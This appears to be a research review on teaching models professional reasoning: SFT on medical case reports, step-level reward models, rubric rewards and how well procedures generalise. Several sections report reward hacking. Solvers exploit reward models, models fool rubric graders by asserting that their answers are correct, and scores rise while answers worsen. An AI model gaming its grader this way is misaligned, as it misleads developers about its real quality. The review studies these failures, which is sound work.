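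R_i is the set of reasons in case report i, T_i is the set of reasons in the model's trace, and N is the number of cases. If the doctors gave three reasons and the trace contains two of them, recall for that case is 67%. These are the results before and after SFT:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.4% → 24.9% | 28.7% → 42.5% | 32.4% → 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.1% → 27.8% | 33.2% → 47.9% | 45.1% → 48.5% |
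| MedReason-8B | 24.8% → 30.3% | 38.2% → 50.1% | 40.7% → 52.2% |
| *Comparison: DeepSeek-R1, no further training* | 32.0% | 48.0% | 64.2% |
| *Comparison: OpenAI o3, no further training* | 47.0% | 64.5% | – |

(The paper's abstract gives average relative gains of 29% in accuracy and 41% in recall. These seem to be the wrong way round, since the table works out at 41% for pass@10 and 29% for recall.)

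The gains carried over to 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where pass@10 rose by 5 to 13 points. MedReason-8B, which had already trained on model-written medical reasoning, improved by only one point when given a single attempt.

This looks better than the results in mathematics, where SFT on finished human solutions helped little or made models worse. One difference is that Wu and colleagues had thousands of cases, while the NVIDIA team had 50 problems. Another is that diagnosing a rare disease depends heavily on facts, which the case reports supply. But the models may have learned mainly from the diagnoses rather than the reasoning. Wu and colleagues didn't train a model on the diagnoses alone, so their experiment can't rule this out.

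### Did the doctors' reasoning make the difference?

Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, trained models on the diagnoses alone, using the same dataset, and compared this with other kinds of training. AI judges graded the diagnosis and the quality of the reasoning from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale of 0 to 100. A diagnosis score of 32 therefore doesn't mean that 32% of the diagnoses were right. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

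| Training | Diagnosis | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason first | 25.7 | 62.4 |
| SFT on diagnoses alone | 31.7 | 63.7 |
| SFT on ordinary reasoning traces | 32.1 | 60.8 |
| SFT on arguments written by DeepSeek-R1, in three stages | 32.6 | 72.8 |
| GRPO | 32.8 | 73.1 |

Training on diagnoses alone produced most of the gain in diagnosis score that the best method achieved. With ordinary reasoning traces, the diagnosis score was only 0.4 points higher and the reasoning score was about 3 points lower. Those traces may not be the doctors' own reasoning, so the comparison is only indirect evidence of how much that reasoning helps. But the figures suggest that much of the accuracy gain from case reports comes from learning which diagnosis goes with which presentation.

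The figures need independent confirmation, though. In every row, the diagnosis score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is within 0.1 points of Qwen's. Two different models would normally differ by more than that on 897 cases, and in Wu and colleagues' experiment the same two models scored three points apart on a single attempt.

The three-stage method teaches a professional way of arguing, but uses text written by a model. It follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a claim needs evidence, a reason why the evidence supports it, an answer to rival claims and a statement of how certain it is. DeepSeek-R1 wrote several arguments for each case, and an automatic scoring system picked the best. The student model first learned to collect findings and list possible diagnoses, then to defend the leading diagnosis against the others, and finally to reach a conclusion with a suitable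 degree of certainty.

The judges looked for the same elements that the training text contained, so a high reasoning score was to be expected. Clinicians who didn't know which system had produced each answer also preferred the three-stage model on a sample of 50 cases. They scored its reasoning at 71.0, compared with 54.5 for the model trained on ordinary reasoning traces, but they used the same criteria as the judges.

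One possible weakness of case reports is that their writers already know the diagnosis. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) makes this objection to the explanations in another medical dataset, MMedBench, which leave out much of the uncertainty of real practice. GPT-5-mini wrote new traces that reason forward from the question, and models generally did better after training on them, though they did slightly worse on questions in Chinese. The NVIDIA volunteers' solutions did not improve when the team rearranged them into an order of discovery. GPT-5-mini, however, wrote its traces from scratch, so their advantage could come from the model's style as well as from the order.

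Case reports can also supply questions instead of reasoning to copy. In *CasePlay* (2026), one model reads a report and writes multiple-choice questions about it, and a second model learns by reinforcement learning to answer them without seeing the report. The first model earns more for questions of medium difficulty:

$$r = 1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

Here *a* is the share of the second model's attempts that are correct. A question it answers correctly half the time scores 1, and a question it always or never gets right scores 0. A badly written question can be of medium difficulty too, so the second model also grades each question on whether it requires several clues, several steps of reasoning and a choice between plausible options.

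With 4,281 reports, this training raised a Qwen3-8B model's average accuracy on seven tests from 63.1% to 66.2%. The model had started at 41.0%, so most of its improvement came from an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning on material from the same reports. The method makes good use of what doctors recorded about their patients, but a model writes the answer key, which can be wrong, and the training doesn't use anyone's reasoning about the case as an example.

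### A right diagnosis for the wrong reason

One test case from Wu and colleagues shows both what a model can learn from a differential diagnosis and what can go wrong. A patient with Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body, became psychotic after a liver transplant. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other explanations. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct diagnosed psychosis caused by the transplant and gave one of the doctors' three reasons. After training, it diagnosed schizophrenia, and the judge credited it with all three.

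| Possible explanation | Doctors' reason for rejecting it | Trained model's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Return of Wilson disease | No build-up of copper or abnormal copper metabolism | No copper deposits on the brain scan |
| Side effect of tacrolimus, a transplant drug | The drug level had not risen before the psychosis began, and the psychosis continued after it fell | The drug level was low |
| Drug use or another illness | No evidence of either | Considered and excluded |
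| Rejection of the new liver after missed doses | Not among the extracted reasons | The drug level was low |

The trained model has learned the form of a differential diagnosis, in which it names an alternative and cites a finding to exclude it. But the last row is wrong to exclude rejection because of a low tacrolimus level. Tacrolimus stops the body from rejecting the transplant, so a low level, which is expected after missed doses, makes rejection more likely. The low level is reasonable evidence against a side effect of the drug. Although the diagnosis of schizophrenia was right, a doctor who followed the model's reasoning could fail to check the liver of a patient who had stopped taking tacrolimus.

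Reasoning recall can't detect this error because it credits a model for including the doctors' reasons but doesn't penalize it for adding false ones. Recall also tended to be higher for models that wrote longer traces (a correlation of 0.79), so a model can score well partly by mentioning more possibilities.

These limits affect a result from *MedGuideX* (2026), which trains a model on clinical guidelines converted into executable logic. Like MYCIN, it encodes medical knowledge as rules, but it uses them to produce training material. The 9B model recalled 62.8% of the doctors' reasons on MedCaseReasoning, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5. Wu and colleagues left o3's recall out of their results because OpenAI doesn't release the model's full traces, and the comparison with GPT-5 may have the same problem. A physician also compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the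 guideline-trained model had its largest advantages in completeness and in keeping to the evidence of the case.

Checking every step is a more direct way to find unsafe reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) does this for a model trained on a teacher model's medical reasoning traces. The training improved accuracy and calibration on 1,273 medical exam questions. But on the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, an AI judge found errors in 22.1% of the steps before training and 37.5% afterwards. The increase is 12.1 percentage points when each question counts equally, regardless of its number of steps. A better exam score therefore doesn't guarantee better reasoning, even on the questions a model gets right. Because the teacher was a model, the result doesn't show whether training on clinicians' own reasoning would have the same effect.

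### Common conditions and incomplete information

Doctors usually publish a case because it is rare or difficult, so case reports are a poor sample of the patients they see. Case reports also present the evidence all at once, whereas a doctor forms a first impression and revises it as results arrive. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with 1,238 questions from a collection based on American medical licensing exams, which mostly concern common conditions. It divides each question into stages, such as the patient's account, the physical examination and the laboratory results. At each stage, the dataset gives the new findings, the diagnoses to suspect so far and the reason for suspecting them.

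Four physicians annotated 680 of the questions, starting from a small model's drafts, nearly all of which needed major changes. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the other 558, and a physician and a medical student reviewed them. More than half of DeepSeek-R1's drafts went into the dataset unedited, so the training text mixes human reasoning with model reasoning that a clinician approved.

Choi and colleagues compared training on these staged annotations with training on model-written traces for the same questions, taken from the training data of the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1. They scored the suspected diagnoses with F1, which penalizes both missed and wrong diagnoses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.40 before training, 0.43 after training on the model-written traces and 0.50 after training on the staged annotations. The 32B version scored 0.43, 0.43 and 0.54 in the same three conditions. OpenAI's o3-mini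 scored 0.72 with no further training.

The comparison favours the staged annotations, but they differ from the model-written traces in more than authorship. The annotations gave the student practice at diagnosing from partial information, which the test also required, whereas the model-written traces started from the complete case. A fairer comparison would use staged traces written by a model, with no human editing.

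In this test, the models received the correct impressions from earlier stages. In practice, a model would have to build on its own earlier impressions. When Choi and colleagues tested this, the trained 32B model's score fell from 0.54 to 0.01, and o3-mini's fell from 0.72 to 0.10. Once o3-mini had given a wrong impression, it did not recover in any of 275 cases. Choi and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that carry over from one stage to the next. But o3-mini's score fell by 0.52 even at the first stage, where there is no earlier impression to carry over, so something else about the test must also have made it harder.

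The exam questions cover common conditions, but they are tidier than real cases because the question writer has already picked out the relevant findings. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues tested their models on the records of ordinary patients. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) uses clinical records, but it trains the model on what later happened to the patients, not on doctors' reasoning. The model's calibration and predictions improved. In 50 matched examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the trained model's reasoning 84% of the time, often because it was more detailed and more closely tied to the patient's history. An AI judge's choices are weak evidence that the reasoning is medically sound, but the result raises the possibility that a model can learn to reason better in a profession without seeing any professional's reasoning.

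### Training specialists without written reasoning

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, study what happens to a model's reasoning when it trains only on questions and answers. They describe the probability of an answer a to a question q as a sum over all the traces τ that lead to it:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{\tau \to a} p(\tau \mid q)$$

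Training on answers makes a model more likely to reach the correct answer, but doesn't determine which reasoning it uses to get there. In a hypothetical case, a tenant falls on a broken stair and sues her landlord, and the court dismisses the claim because she filed it too late. A model could learn to predict "dismissed" from the deadline, from a mistaken belief that landlords aren't responsible for stairs, or with no reasoning at all. All three fit the training example equally well, but only the first would help the model judge a similar claim filed on time. A lawyer's written analysis would show the model which rule decided the case.

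In the main experiment, Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14 kinds of chemistry task about understanding and generating molecules, using only questions and answers. They compared updating all of the model's parameters with updating only selected layers and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They counted a trace as complete if it had one properly opened and closed reasoning section, whether or not the reasoning was correct.

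| Training | The 14 tasks | Other chemistry tests | General reasoning, mathematics and coding | Complete traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 | 87.9% |
| All parameters | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 | 8.9% |
| LoRA | 28.6 | 60.4 | 42.7 | 41.4% |
| Selected layers | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 | 92.5% |

Written reasoning was not needed to raise scores on the trained tasks. The highest-scoring model had almost stopped producing complete reasoning traces, and the few it completed averaged 233 words, down from 2,476 before training. It also got worse at other chemistry questions and at general reasoning. Updating only selected layers preserved the traces and the general abilities but lost most of the gain on the trained tasks.

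Tu and colleagues then used the specialists as teachers. They had each specialist write reasoning traces, kept the complete ones that led to the right answer, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, the student, on them. The students showed the same pattern of strengths as their teachers. The student of the fully trained specialist scored 40.6 on the chemistry tasks and 25.2 on the general tests, while the student of the selected-layers specialist scored 29.5 on chemistry and 42.1 on the general tests. A student trained on traces from the original model, which had no specialist training, scored 21.1 on the chemistry tasks, so learning the answers first made a model a better source of traces.

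The student's score fell from 19.3 to 17.9 when it was trained on explanations that the original model wrote after seeing the correct answers. STaR rationalization had failed in a similar way in Mendes and colleagues' experiments. None of the training data contained a chemist's own account of how to analyse a molecule or a reaction, so the study does not show how much such an account would add.

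## What changes when experts grade reasoning instead of writing it?

When an expert grades a model's attempt, the model doesn't have to imitate text unlike its own, which was one of the main difficulties with human solutions. The expert can also mark down a false reason that happens to lead to a right answer. But reinforcement learning can produce millions of attempts, far more than people could read, so developers need an automatic substitute for the expert. The quality of its grading limits how well the model can be trained.

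### From a judgement to a reward

One substitute for human graders is a reward model, a language model trained to predict people's judgements. For process supervision, people label the steps of many model-written solutions as right or wrong, and a step-level reward model learns from these labels to estimate the probability that each step of a new solution is right. Outcome supervision needs only one label for the whole solution, which a program can usually supply by checking the final answer.

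The other substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A person writes the criteria in advance, and a grader model checks which ones an answer meets.

Both methods can score the faulty solution to √(x + 6) = x that came up earlier:

> Squaring gives x² − x − 6 = 0. The roots are 3 and −2. Take the larger one, so x = 3.

A check of the final answer gives the solution full marks, although its reason for choosing 3 is false. Suppose a step-level reward model gives the three steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10 of being correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies such probabilities to score a whole solution, so this one scores about 0.10.

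A rubric for the same problem might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives x = 3 as the only solution | 5 | Yes |
| Derives the correct quadratic | 2 | Yes |
| Tests both roots in the original equation | 3 | No |

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The answer scores 7/10, or 0.7. RLVR is the special case in which the rubric has a single criterion (*Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025).

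The scores differ so much because one method multiplies step probabilities and the other adds rubric points. When probabilities are multiplied, one bad step gives the whole solution a low score, but with a rubric a model can make up for a failing with points elsewhere. The rubric also has no criterion that covers the false reason. A criterion that deducted 4 points for an invalid argument would lower the score to 0.3, but whoever writes the rubric would have to think of it beforehand.

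### The first experiments with step labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Human annotators read a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions alongside reference solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

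For each test problem, a model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong. Human raters also checked about 200 solutions per model that reached the right answer, to see whether any step was wrong.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
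| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
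| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the step-level reward model | Step-level reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on human solutions made little difference to the accuracy of final answers but was associated with fewer wrong steps. Accuracy scores don't measure this benefit of expert solutions. For example, one solution from the model rewarded only for final answers includes the false step "there are 2 days in a day", but still reaches the correct two-day total of 12 masks for a character who uses 6 a day.

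The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at reducing wrong steps, although it was trained only on final answers. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where bad reasoning is less likely to lead to a wrong answer.

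The human raters often disagreed. For the model in the fifth row, both raters found a mistake in one of the 200 solutions (0.5%), while at least one rater found a mistake in thirteen (6.5%). The differences between the last four rows are therefore too small to rank the methods. People grading a diagnosis or a legal argument may well disagree more than these raters did about grade-school arithmetic.

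A reward model can also help decide when to withhold an answer. When the model in the fifth row declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, its error rate fell from 14.1% on all questions to 2.7% on the ones it answered.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a much larger experiment on the harder MATH problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. The labellers were paid workers who first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route. Most of the solutions they labelled had wrong answers but high scores from the current reward model, so these exposed mistakes the reward model had missed.

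The resulting reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 problems, selecting from up to 1,860 attempts at each. On 234 questions from new science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller comparison using identical ones. Training on step labels again produced better results, but in that experiment the large reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

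Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final answers between the two kinds of supervision. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the small number of step labels in the earlier study. Their own experiment is narrower than its influence suggests, because they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver. They also counted a choice as correct if the final answer was right, so their scores don't measure how often right answers came from wrong steps.

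### Why DeepSeek set step-level rewards aside

Training the solver against a step-level reward model turned out to be harder. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists the method among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- Outside neatly written mathematics, it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough.
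- The solver learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. The developers then have to retrain the reward model, which costs computing power and complicates the training.

DeepSeek instead used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, mainly by checking final answers. The team still considers step-level reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which is close to how Lightman and colleagues used theirs.

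Researchers have since looked for labels that require less human work. In Math-Shepherd, one of the methods that *LeanPRM* (2026) reviews, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score depends on how many of the finishes are correct. This brings back a weakness of outcome supervision. In the example above, any solution that continues from "Take the larger one, so x = 3" will end in 3, so the bad step would get full marks. PRIME, which *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, learns its step rewards from final-answer labels alone. In *LeanPRM* itself, the expert is a program, because the labels are based on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

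Other projects apply step-level grading to professional work. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a reward model, built with guidance from medical experts, that scores each statement in a clinical note. In one example, it scored a plan containing invented treatments 0.0067. *BioPRM* (2026) does something similar for laboratory protocols. *PRO-Step* (2026) grades answers based on retrieved documents, where a step can be logical but lack support in the source. Its reward model generates an explanation before giving a verdict.

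The basic difficulties remain. Research cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) found that step-level reward models typically do badly on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) repeats DeepSeek's warning that a solver can raise its reward without improving its reasoning.

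### Rubrics for answers no program can check

Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks like medical advice and research plans, which have no single final answer to compare with a key. The best-known collection of expert criteria is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote its rubrics.

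*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion adds or subtracts points. In a made-up example, a parent asks about a two-month-old with a fever, and the rubric gives 8 points for advising urgent care and 3 for asking about feeding, but subtracts 6 for suggesting aspirin, which is dangerous for children. HealthBench uses rubrics to test models, but the same kind of rubric can serve as a reward in training. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than their average, and that they were particularly weak in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

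Writing thousands of rubrics is expensive, so developers want to know whether a model could write them instead. Two experiments trained models with human-written and model-written rubrics. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), human-written rubrics gave better results than model-written ones on 7 of 9 measures. The best results came from human-written rubrics plus criteria that a model added during training by comparing pairs of answers.

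*ClinAlign* (2026) compared model-drafted medical rubrics with the same rubrics after physicians edited them. The drafts alone produced strong gains, and the edited versions did better, especially on HealthBench. Some advantage there is expected, because HealthBench also grades by physicians' criteria. The edited rubrics also helped on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, where this overlap is less of a concern. But rubrics that a model generated from general principles were competitive with the edited ones, and adding such rubrics for 16,872 real medical questions brought further gains. Physicians may therefore be more useful for setting the principles than for checking every rubric.

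Human rubrics are often better because they are more exact. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a study of financial research, found that automatic methods often named the right criterion but left out its value. For example, a criterion that reads "states the discount rate" instead of "states a discount rate of 9%" would let an answer with the wrong rate pass. The study's own expert-guided method reproduced 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria with their values, depending on the benchmark. In *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter than those straight from a model. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a rubric-writing model that moved away from experts' criteria during reinforcement learning. It often dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added general qualities such as accuracy.

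*RubricBench* (2026) compared grading with human-written rubrics to grading with rubrics from Google's Gemini. Two people chose the better of two answers in 100 cases, and were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's. When Gemini did the grading, its accuracy was 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

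Training with model-written rubrics isn't always worse, though. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained with Gemini's rubrics scored highest on a search task and on graduate-level science questions, ahead of one trained with the benchmark's own criteria.

The most convincing evidence for rubric training comes from people who judged the results directly. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after such training, and preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of their judgements. The average grade rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts judged the plans without carrying them out.

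### Higher scores, worse answers

Training reinforces whatever raises a model's reward, and under a rubric the reward can rise without the answer improving. The grader can mistakenly conclude that an answer meets a criterion, or the answer can meet every criterion but neglect something the rubric leaves out.

A model can fool the grader just by claiming that its answer is correct or meets the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that learned to do this and received high scores. At one point in training, all eight attempts got full marks on 41.2% of the prompts, so the rubric score gave GRPO nothing more to learn from on those prompts.

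*Rubric Dropout* describes a way to detect such overclaiming. Every 20 training steps, a stronger grader from a different model family regrades the answers that the training grader marked. If the training grader accepts more and more criteria that the stronger one rejects, the model is probably learning to satisfy its grader. The stronger grader can make mistakes too, so the comparison can warn of a problem but doesn't measure true quality.

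A better grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a medical model with a strong grader, then had three leading models compare its answers with the untrained model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Having the rubric therefore changed the verdict on at least 64% of prompts.

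The judges without the rubric may have been wrong, since they were also AI models and a physician might value some of the details they disliked. But the researchers' explanation is plausible. Most criteria reward an answer for including something, and few penalise an answer for being long, irrelevant or slightly wrong. In the fever example, a model could earn every point by listing all possible causes and precautions, but the parent might then miss the advice to get urgent care.

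*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) deals with the same problem in models trained for medicine, science, writing and dialogue. It proposes merging 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broad requirements, so that a model can't collect points one detail at a time. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) also saw some qualities get worse while the total score rose. Because models favoured the qualities with the most criteria, they suggest comparing answers with one another on each quality separately.

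Reward models trained on preferences are also vulnerable to reward hacking. DeepSeek used them for general tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead the model to exploit them.

### The market for expert graders

Many professionals are now paid to write rubrics and grade answers. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold's February 2026 report for CNN, describes the work of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She works through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Chiao asks questions based on cases from her own practice, as either a patient or a doctor would, and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts write rubrics after consulting others in their field and use them to grade answers. The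 developers train their models to get good grades.

Most figures on the size of this business come from the companies. In February, Mercor said it was paying out more than $1 million a day, and that its annualised revenue had grown from $1 million to over $500 million in less than two years. By August, it claimed to be paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article. That averages about $133 per contractor per day. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook valued the industry at $17 billion or more.

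Advertised pay varies by profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported hourly rates of up to $400 for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. Actual earnings may differ.

Some expertise is hard to put into a rubric. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to write rubrics for jokes, but people disagree about what is funny. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, thinks the company would need experts on the humour of different places. Chiao describes a "gut feeling" about a patient that goes beyond the history and laboratory results. Polanyi thought people could not fully put this kind of knowledge into words, and a rubric can contain only what its author can state.

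An expert who can't explain a judgement can still say which of two answers is better. Such preferences, which developers have long used to train reward models, could in principle capture some of what a rubric leaves out. *JudgmentBench* (2026) explains that nobody has tested this properly in expert fields because researchers lacked rubrics and preferences from the same experts on the same tasks.

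Laboratories publish little about how paid grading affects reliability. Gold's report describes how the work is done and what it pays, but gives no measurements of a model before and after it. DeepSeek has disclosed more than most about its graders, but it trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons judged by another DeepSeek model, not by people. Several of the published rubric experiments use small open models such as Qwen3-8B, and their findings may not carry over to the much larger models that Mercor's clients train.

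## Does a model trained on a procedure follow it on new problems?

Fixed procedures such as long multiplication are a good test of whether training on someone's steps teaches a model the method or only the examples. Experts agree about these procedures, whereas they may disagree about a diagnosis. A program can also check every line of the work and generate as many worked examples as a developer wants. In most experiments of this kind, a program takes the place of the human expert, carrying out the procedure and printing its steps.

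### How errors accumulate

Long procedures are hard even for a model that is good at each step. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

This calculation treats every mistake as permanent. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, also consider a model that can recover. Suppose it goes wrong at any step with probability ε and, once wrong, gets back on track with probability c. In a slightly simplified version of their argument, the chance of being on track after n steps is

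$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1 - s_{n-1})$$

which settles at c/(c + ε) as n grows. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny, because a model that never notices its mistakes can recover only by luck. With ε at 1% and c at 0.01%, the model ends up on track about 1% of the time. But if the model checks its work and catches 9% of its outstanding mistakes at each step, it stays on track 90% of the time, however long the problem is. Self-correction can therefore stop the decline, provided that the model repairs mistakes faster than it makes them.

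Errors at different steps may not be independent either. A model that gets every step wrong on one problem in 100 and every step right on the rest is also 99% accurate per step, but it solves 99% of the problems.

### Multiplying larger numbers

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on long multiplication, with every step written out. For 35 × 90, the text includes "5 x 9 = 45", an instruction to write down the 5 and carry the 4, and then (3 × 9) + 4 = 31. The largest training problems multiplied a three-digit number by a two-digit number. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones.

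The same thing happened when the researchers trained GPT-3 to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as high as possible and no two are neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. After training on lists of five numbers, GPT-3 could not handle lists of six to ten. The researchers also kept training on multiplication for 40 passes through the data, at a cost of $40,000, in case the general method emerged late, but it did not.

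GPT-3 seems to have learned fragments of the procedure, along with some shortcuts. The partial calculations in problems it got right had usually appeared more often in its training data than those in problems it got wrong. One shortcut uses the fact that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 4,837 × 26 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42. Models often got such digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the steps.

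These results describe the models of 2023, when GPT-4 solved only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications without special training. The GPT-3 model also had to write its steps in a fixed format that didn't allow backtracking. Later experiments show that training on written steps can carry over to harder problems. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that this training markedly improved performance on arithmetic with unfamiliar values and on larger versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

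A related dispute is over whether reasoning models can follow a procedure given in the prompt. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested such models on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The models' accuracy collapsed once there were enough discs, and supplying the algorithm did not help. But ten discs take at least 1,023 moves (2ⁿ − 1 for n discs). A model with 99.9% accuracy per move and no self-correction would finish only 36% of such attempts, even if it knew the algorithm perfectly.

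In a 2025 reply, Alex Lawsen objected that the longest solutions did not fit within the models' output limits and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also reported that models could write a short program to print the Tower of Hanoi moves. A model that can't write out thousands of moves is limited, but it may still understand the procedure.

### Right answers from invalid searches

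In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find routes through mazes and checked every step the models wrote. They trained the models on traces from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly explores whichever known place has the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. If the estimates are never too high, it returns the shortest possible route.

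In these mazes, the estimate is the number of rows plus the number of columns between a cell and the goal. A cell that is five moves from the start, and three rows and four columns from the goal, has a total of 5 + 7 = 12. The trace lists each cell as A\* discovers or explores it, with both distances. A checking program replays the model's trace and rejects it at the first illegal step, such as exploring a wall or a cell the search has not yet discovered.

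The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 500,000 example mazes. One model trained on mazes without loops and another on grids with randomly placed walls, where loops can occur. Any legal route to the goal counted as correct, even if it was not the shortest.

| Trained on | Tested on | Right routes | Right routes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | New mazes of the same kind | 79.9% | 97.7% |
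| Mazes without loops | Loop-free mazes with long corridors | 54.0% | 92.0% |
| Mazes without loops | Random walls | 0.0% | – |
| Random walls | New grids of the same kind | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Mazes without loops | 40.8% | 89.0% |

Valmeekam and colleagues stress that some right answers followed invalid traces, which made up 19% of the right answers on the random-wall grids. That is a strict standard, since one bad step among thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid. By the same standard, most of the right answers did come with a flawless search. (A second training run seems to show much lower validity, at 58.9% on the random-wall grids. However, the figures for that run look like shares of all answers. As a share of right answers, 58.9% would be about 91%.)

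Varying the length of the search gave the clearest sign that a model had not learned the general procedure. Another model was trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes whose A\* traces were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long.

| Length of the A\* trace | Right routes | Right routes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
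| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

This pattern suggests that what the model learned was tied to the lengths in its training data. If the only problem were errors accumulating at a constant rate per token, 68% success at around 2,250 tokens would imply roughly 48% at 4,250 tokens and 92% at 500, but its actual scores were much lower at both lengths. In a related test, a model trained on loop-free mazes solved five of 100 grids with almost no obstacles, and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

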